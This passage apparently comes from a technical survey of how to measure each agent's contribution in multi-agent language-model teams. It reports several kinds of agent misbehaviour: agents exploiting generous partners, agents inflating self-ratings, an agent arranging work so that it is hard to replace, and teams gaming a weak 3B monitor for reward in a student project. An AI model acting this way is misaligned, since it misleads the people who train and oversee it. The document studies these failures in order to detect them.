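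Actually removing an agent can also mislead. Without the agent that assigns subtasks, the whole team can stop working, regardless of how much effort that agent was making. Lu and colleagues found that replacing an agent's underlying model spread importance more evenly across such teams, because every role remained filled. But a stronger replacement may do better through ability rather than effort, so the fairest substitute is the same model instructed to do the job.

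Removing an agent also changes what later agents read. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting bias is at most the range of the later expected rewards times the size of the shift in those agents' inputs. The bias is zero if no other agent reads the removed agent's messages.

Removing an agent sometimes improves a team. On a benchmark of office tasks, Lu and colleagues removed one agent, which raised the success rate by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. Rewriting the prompts of one to three agents raised the success rate by 10.5 to 15 points, so a harmful agent may be worth repairing.

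### When two workers both look idle

Single removals fail when teammates can stand in for each other. Suppose one worker is as good as two, so the team succeeds with probability 0.9 if anyone works and 0.1 if nobody does. Removing agents lowers the success rate by these amounts:

| | Remove agent 1 | Remove agent 2 | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always work | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Agent 1 works, agent 2 always idles | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
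| Agent 1 works, agent 2 steps in if needed | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the first row, both agents work, but each looks idle when the trainer removes it alone. Removing both reveals the overlap, which the trainer can measure by subtracting the two separate losses from the joint loss. This gives 0.8 in the first row and 0 in the second. In the original costless game with both agents working, the result is $0.8-0.2-0.2=0.4$, a partial overlap. A negative result would mean that the agents need each other.

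Pair removal can't distinguish the first row from the third, where agent 2 is a backup. To tell them apart, the trainer has to look at how much agent 2 does while agent 1 is present.

Lu and colleagues found this confound in a real team. Two agents on the office benchmark had the same role, and the second added nothing once the first was there. Leave-one-out scores were near zero for most of the team, although Shapley values showed that agents contributed in smaller groups. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (2026) reports the same pattern within a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can draw on. Removing either of two redundant parts barely changed the score, but removing both clearly lowered it.

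Removing pairs of agents isn't always enough. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) discusses three identical, perfect agents that all get zero leave-one-out credit. Removing any two still leaves one that can do the job, so the trainer would have to remove all three. A team of ten already has 45 pairs, so it makes sense to start with members that have similar roles or produce similar outputs.

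### Changing the partners

Removal tests show what an agent contributes to its present team. They don't show how it would treat somebody else. In the repeated costly game, where work costs the worker 0.3, new partners separate four kinds of agent:

| Agent's policy | Beside a steady worker | Beside a steady idler | What a selfish learner picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | Works | Works | To idle |
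| Reciprocates | Works | Idles | To work |
| Maximises its immediate payoff | Idles | Works | To idle |
| Always idles | Idles | Idles | To work alone |

The last two policies exploit a steady worker, which earns 0.4 instead of the 0.6 it would earn with a cooperative partner. It is therefore worth recording the partner's earnings, as Agapiou and colleagues suggest, to detect harm to others. An agent that always idles could be lazy or could have learned to exploit partners that never retaliate. Forcing the agent to work, as in the replacement test, shows which explanation is correct.

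Melting Pot tests trained agents with partners they have never met. In one Clean Up test, four trained agents join three free riders, which shows whether the trained agents keep the river clean when others take advantage. In another, six trained agents join a reciprocator that cleans only when at least two others are cleaning. These partners follow fixed policies, so the tests don't cover the table's last column. Testing for that requires training a new learner against a frozen copy of the agent, as Piche and colleagues did.

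Some released language models already contribute less when their partners are generous. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested models in a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must pay enough into a common pool to avoid a possible loss. It reports that most models paid less as the number of Grok 4.20 agents, which gave generously, rose from one to five.

With five such partners, three models paid less than an equal share. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped paying once the pool was full, when further payments would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna paid less from the start, while the pool was still short, which left more for its partners to cover. Luna's behaviour is much closer to exploitation, but a tester who looked only at the totals would miss the difference.

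### Effort, influence and accuracy

Malenfant directly measured costly help in the text game where an agent can pay to uncover a hazard in its partner's task. An agent benefits from refusing once the fee exceeds 0.15, but the pair does better with both helping until the fee reaches 0.30. GPT-5.6 Sol helped 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. So it kept helping through most of the range where free riding would have benefited it, and mostly stopped where helping no longer benefited the pair.

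An agent may give something up to get information yet fail to contribute it to the team. Gemma 2 2B, for example, uncovered a hazard in 77.8% of its opportunities but successfully passed on the information in only 9.2%.

Accuracy can mislead even more. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark 1.1's prompts, and the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which agents helped at their own expense fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts told the agents to avoid the option with the highest visible value, which was always the dangerous one in the original game. Success with these prompts fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. The original prompts scored 89.1% and 100% in those two versions.

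Skipping the fee was efficient while the pattern held, so this wasn't necessarily free riding. But anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have concluded that the agents had learned to help each other.

Malenfant then rewarded help only if it improved on the best alternative without it, whatever the hidden hazard was. Muse Spark now helped every time and succeeded in all three versions. But its help beat the best replay without help in only 7% to 41% of opportunities, depending on the version, so the help was often redundant.

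Influence on teammates is an equally poor measure of usefulness. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated peers supported a wrong answer. With two peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on GAIA, a test of general assistants, fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. The attention-blocking test that Zhang and colleagues used to detect laziness could rate these peers as major contributors.

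Much of the effect that Shehata and Li call cognitive loafing is conformity. In one condition, 68% of the models' private reasoning was valid but only 23% of their answers were correct, so the models often reasoned correctly and then discarded the result.

An agent's position can also make it look more useful than it is. Jiang and colleagues traced each point in a medical team's answers to the agents that supplied it, and also measured the loss from removing agents one at a time. The agent that assessed risks supplied 38% of the scored content, but removing it caused only 5% of the total loss. The agent that wrote the recommended next steps supplied 22%, and removing it caused 78% of the loss. Later agents may have been able to reconstruct the risk assessment, while no agent could replace a missing recommendation. The tracing relies on a language model's judgement, so the content shares are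 estimates.

### Gaming the credit signal

A test becomes less trustworthy once agents train on its result. SEPO, for example, divides credit partly by the agents' own ratings, which gives them a reason to rate themselves highly.

Untrained models don't seem especially boastful. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) asked members of pairs how much credit they deserved after a success and how much blame after a failure. The models favoured themselves less than humans did, and chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of trials. This is weak evidence of what they would do after training that rewarded a higher rating.

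Ratings by teammates are somewhat safer than self-ratings. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a study of 12 agents, peer scores tracked accuracy better than self-scores on a test of truthfulness. But the peer scores also changed with the order of the answers and whether raters could see who wrote them. A trainer can check for inflation by comparing ratings with replacement tests during training. If an agent's ratings rise while its measured contribution stays the same, it is probably learning to promote its work to teammates.

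An agent can game removal scores in a different way, by making itself hard to replace. In the earlier example, masking the worker that told its teammates not to check its findings cut the team's success rate from 80% to 10%, but replacing it with one that let teammates check and repeat its findings would raise success to 90%. If removing an agent sharply lowers success but replacing it raises success, the team depends on the agent only because of how the agent has arranged the work.

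### A student experiment with a weak monitor

*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a Stanford University course project by Park, compared ways of assigning credit when the reward is easy to game. Park trained teams of three 8-billion-parameter language models to solve programming problems. The agents talked in a channel that their instructions described as private. A weaker 3-billion-parameter model read the conversation and the code and set the reward, without seeing the tests that determined whether the code worked.

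Under joint credit, every agent received the monitor's score. Counterfactual credit subtracted the score after redrawing one agent's contribution and leaving the others' unchanged. A third rule had the monitor grade each agent separately. Park trained each version five times for 240 steps and tested it on 50 new problems:

| | Code that passed | Monitor's score | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
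| Team, joint credit | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The difference in excess score between joint and counterfactual credit is about 2.6 standard errors, but the difference in working code is only about 1.5. Individual grades did no better than joint credit, probably because the monitor graded code inaccurately, giving an average score of 0.61 to code that failed and 0.73 to code that passed.

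It isn't clear why counterfactual credit helped. If the subtracted score didn't depend on what the agent had written, it would be a baseline, and the agents would still be learning to raise the monitor's score. But the agents took turns, and the subtracted score was computed with teammates' messages held fixed, even if they were replies to the agent's original contribution. The subtracted score could therefore depend on that contribution, as it does in SHARP, so counterfactual credit may have changed the objective. It may also have been slower to raise the monitor's score, which ended lower than under joint credit.

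Park also tested for free riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model. The monitor's score changed by at most 0.03 in the three-agent teams, and Park concluded that there was little free riding. But the score would also change very little if the replaced agent had been idle or redundant, or if it had been working but training had barely improved it. The text and the table are inconsistent about the direction of the change in two of the four settings. Silencing the agents one at a time and in pairs, and scoring the code with the hidden tests, would have been a better check.
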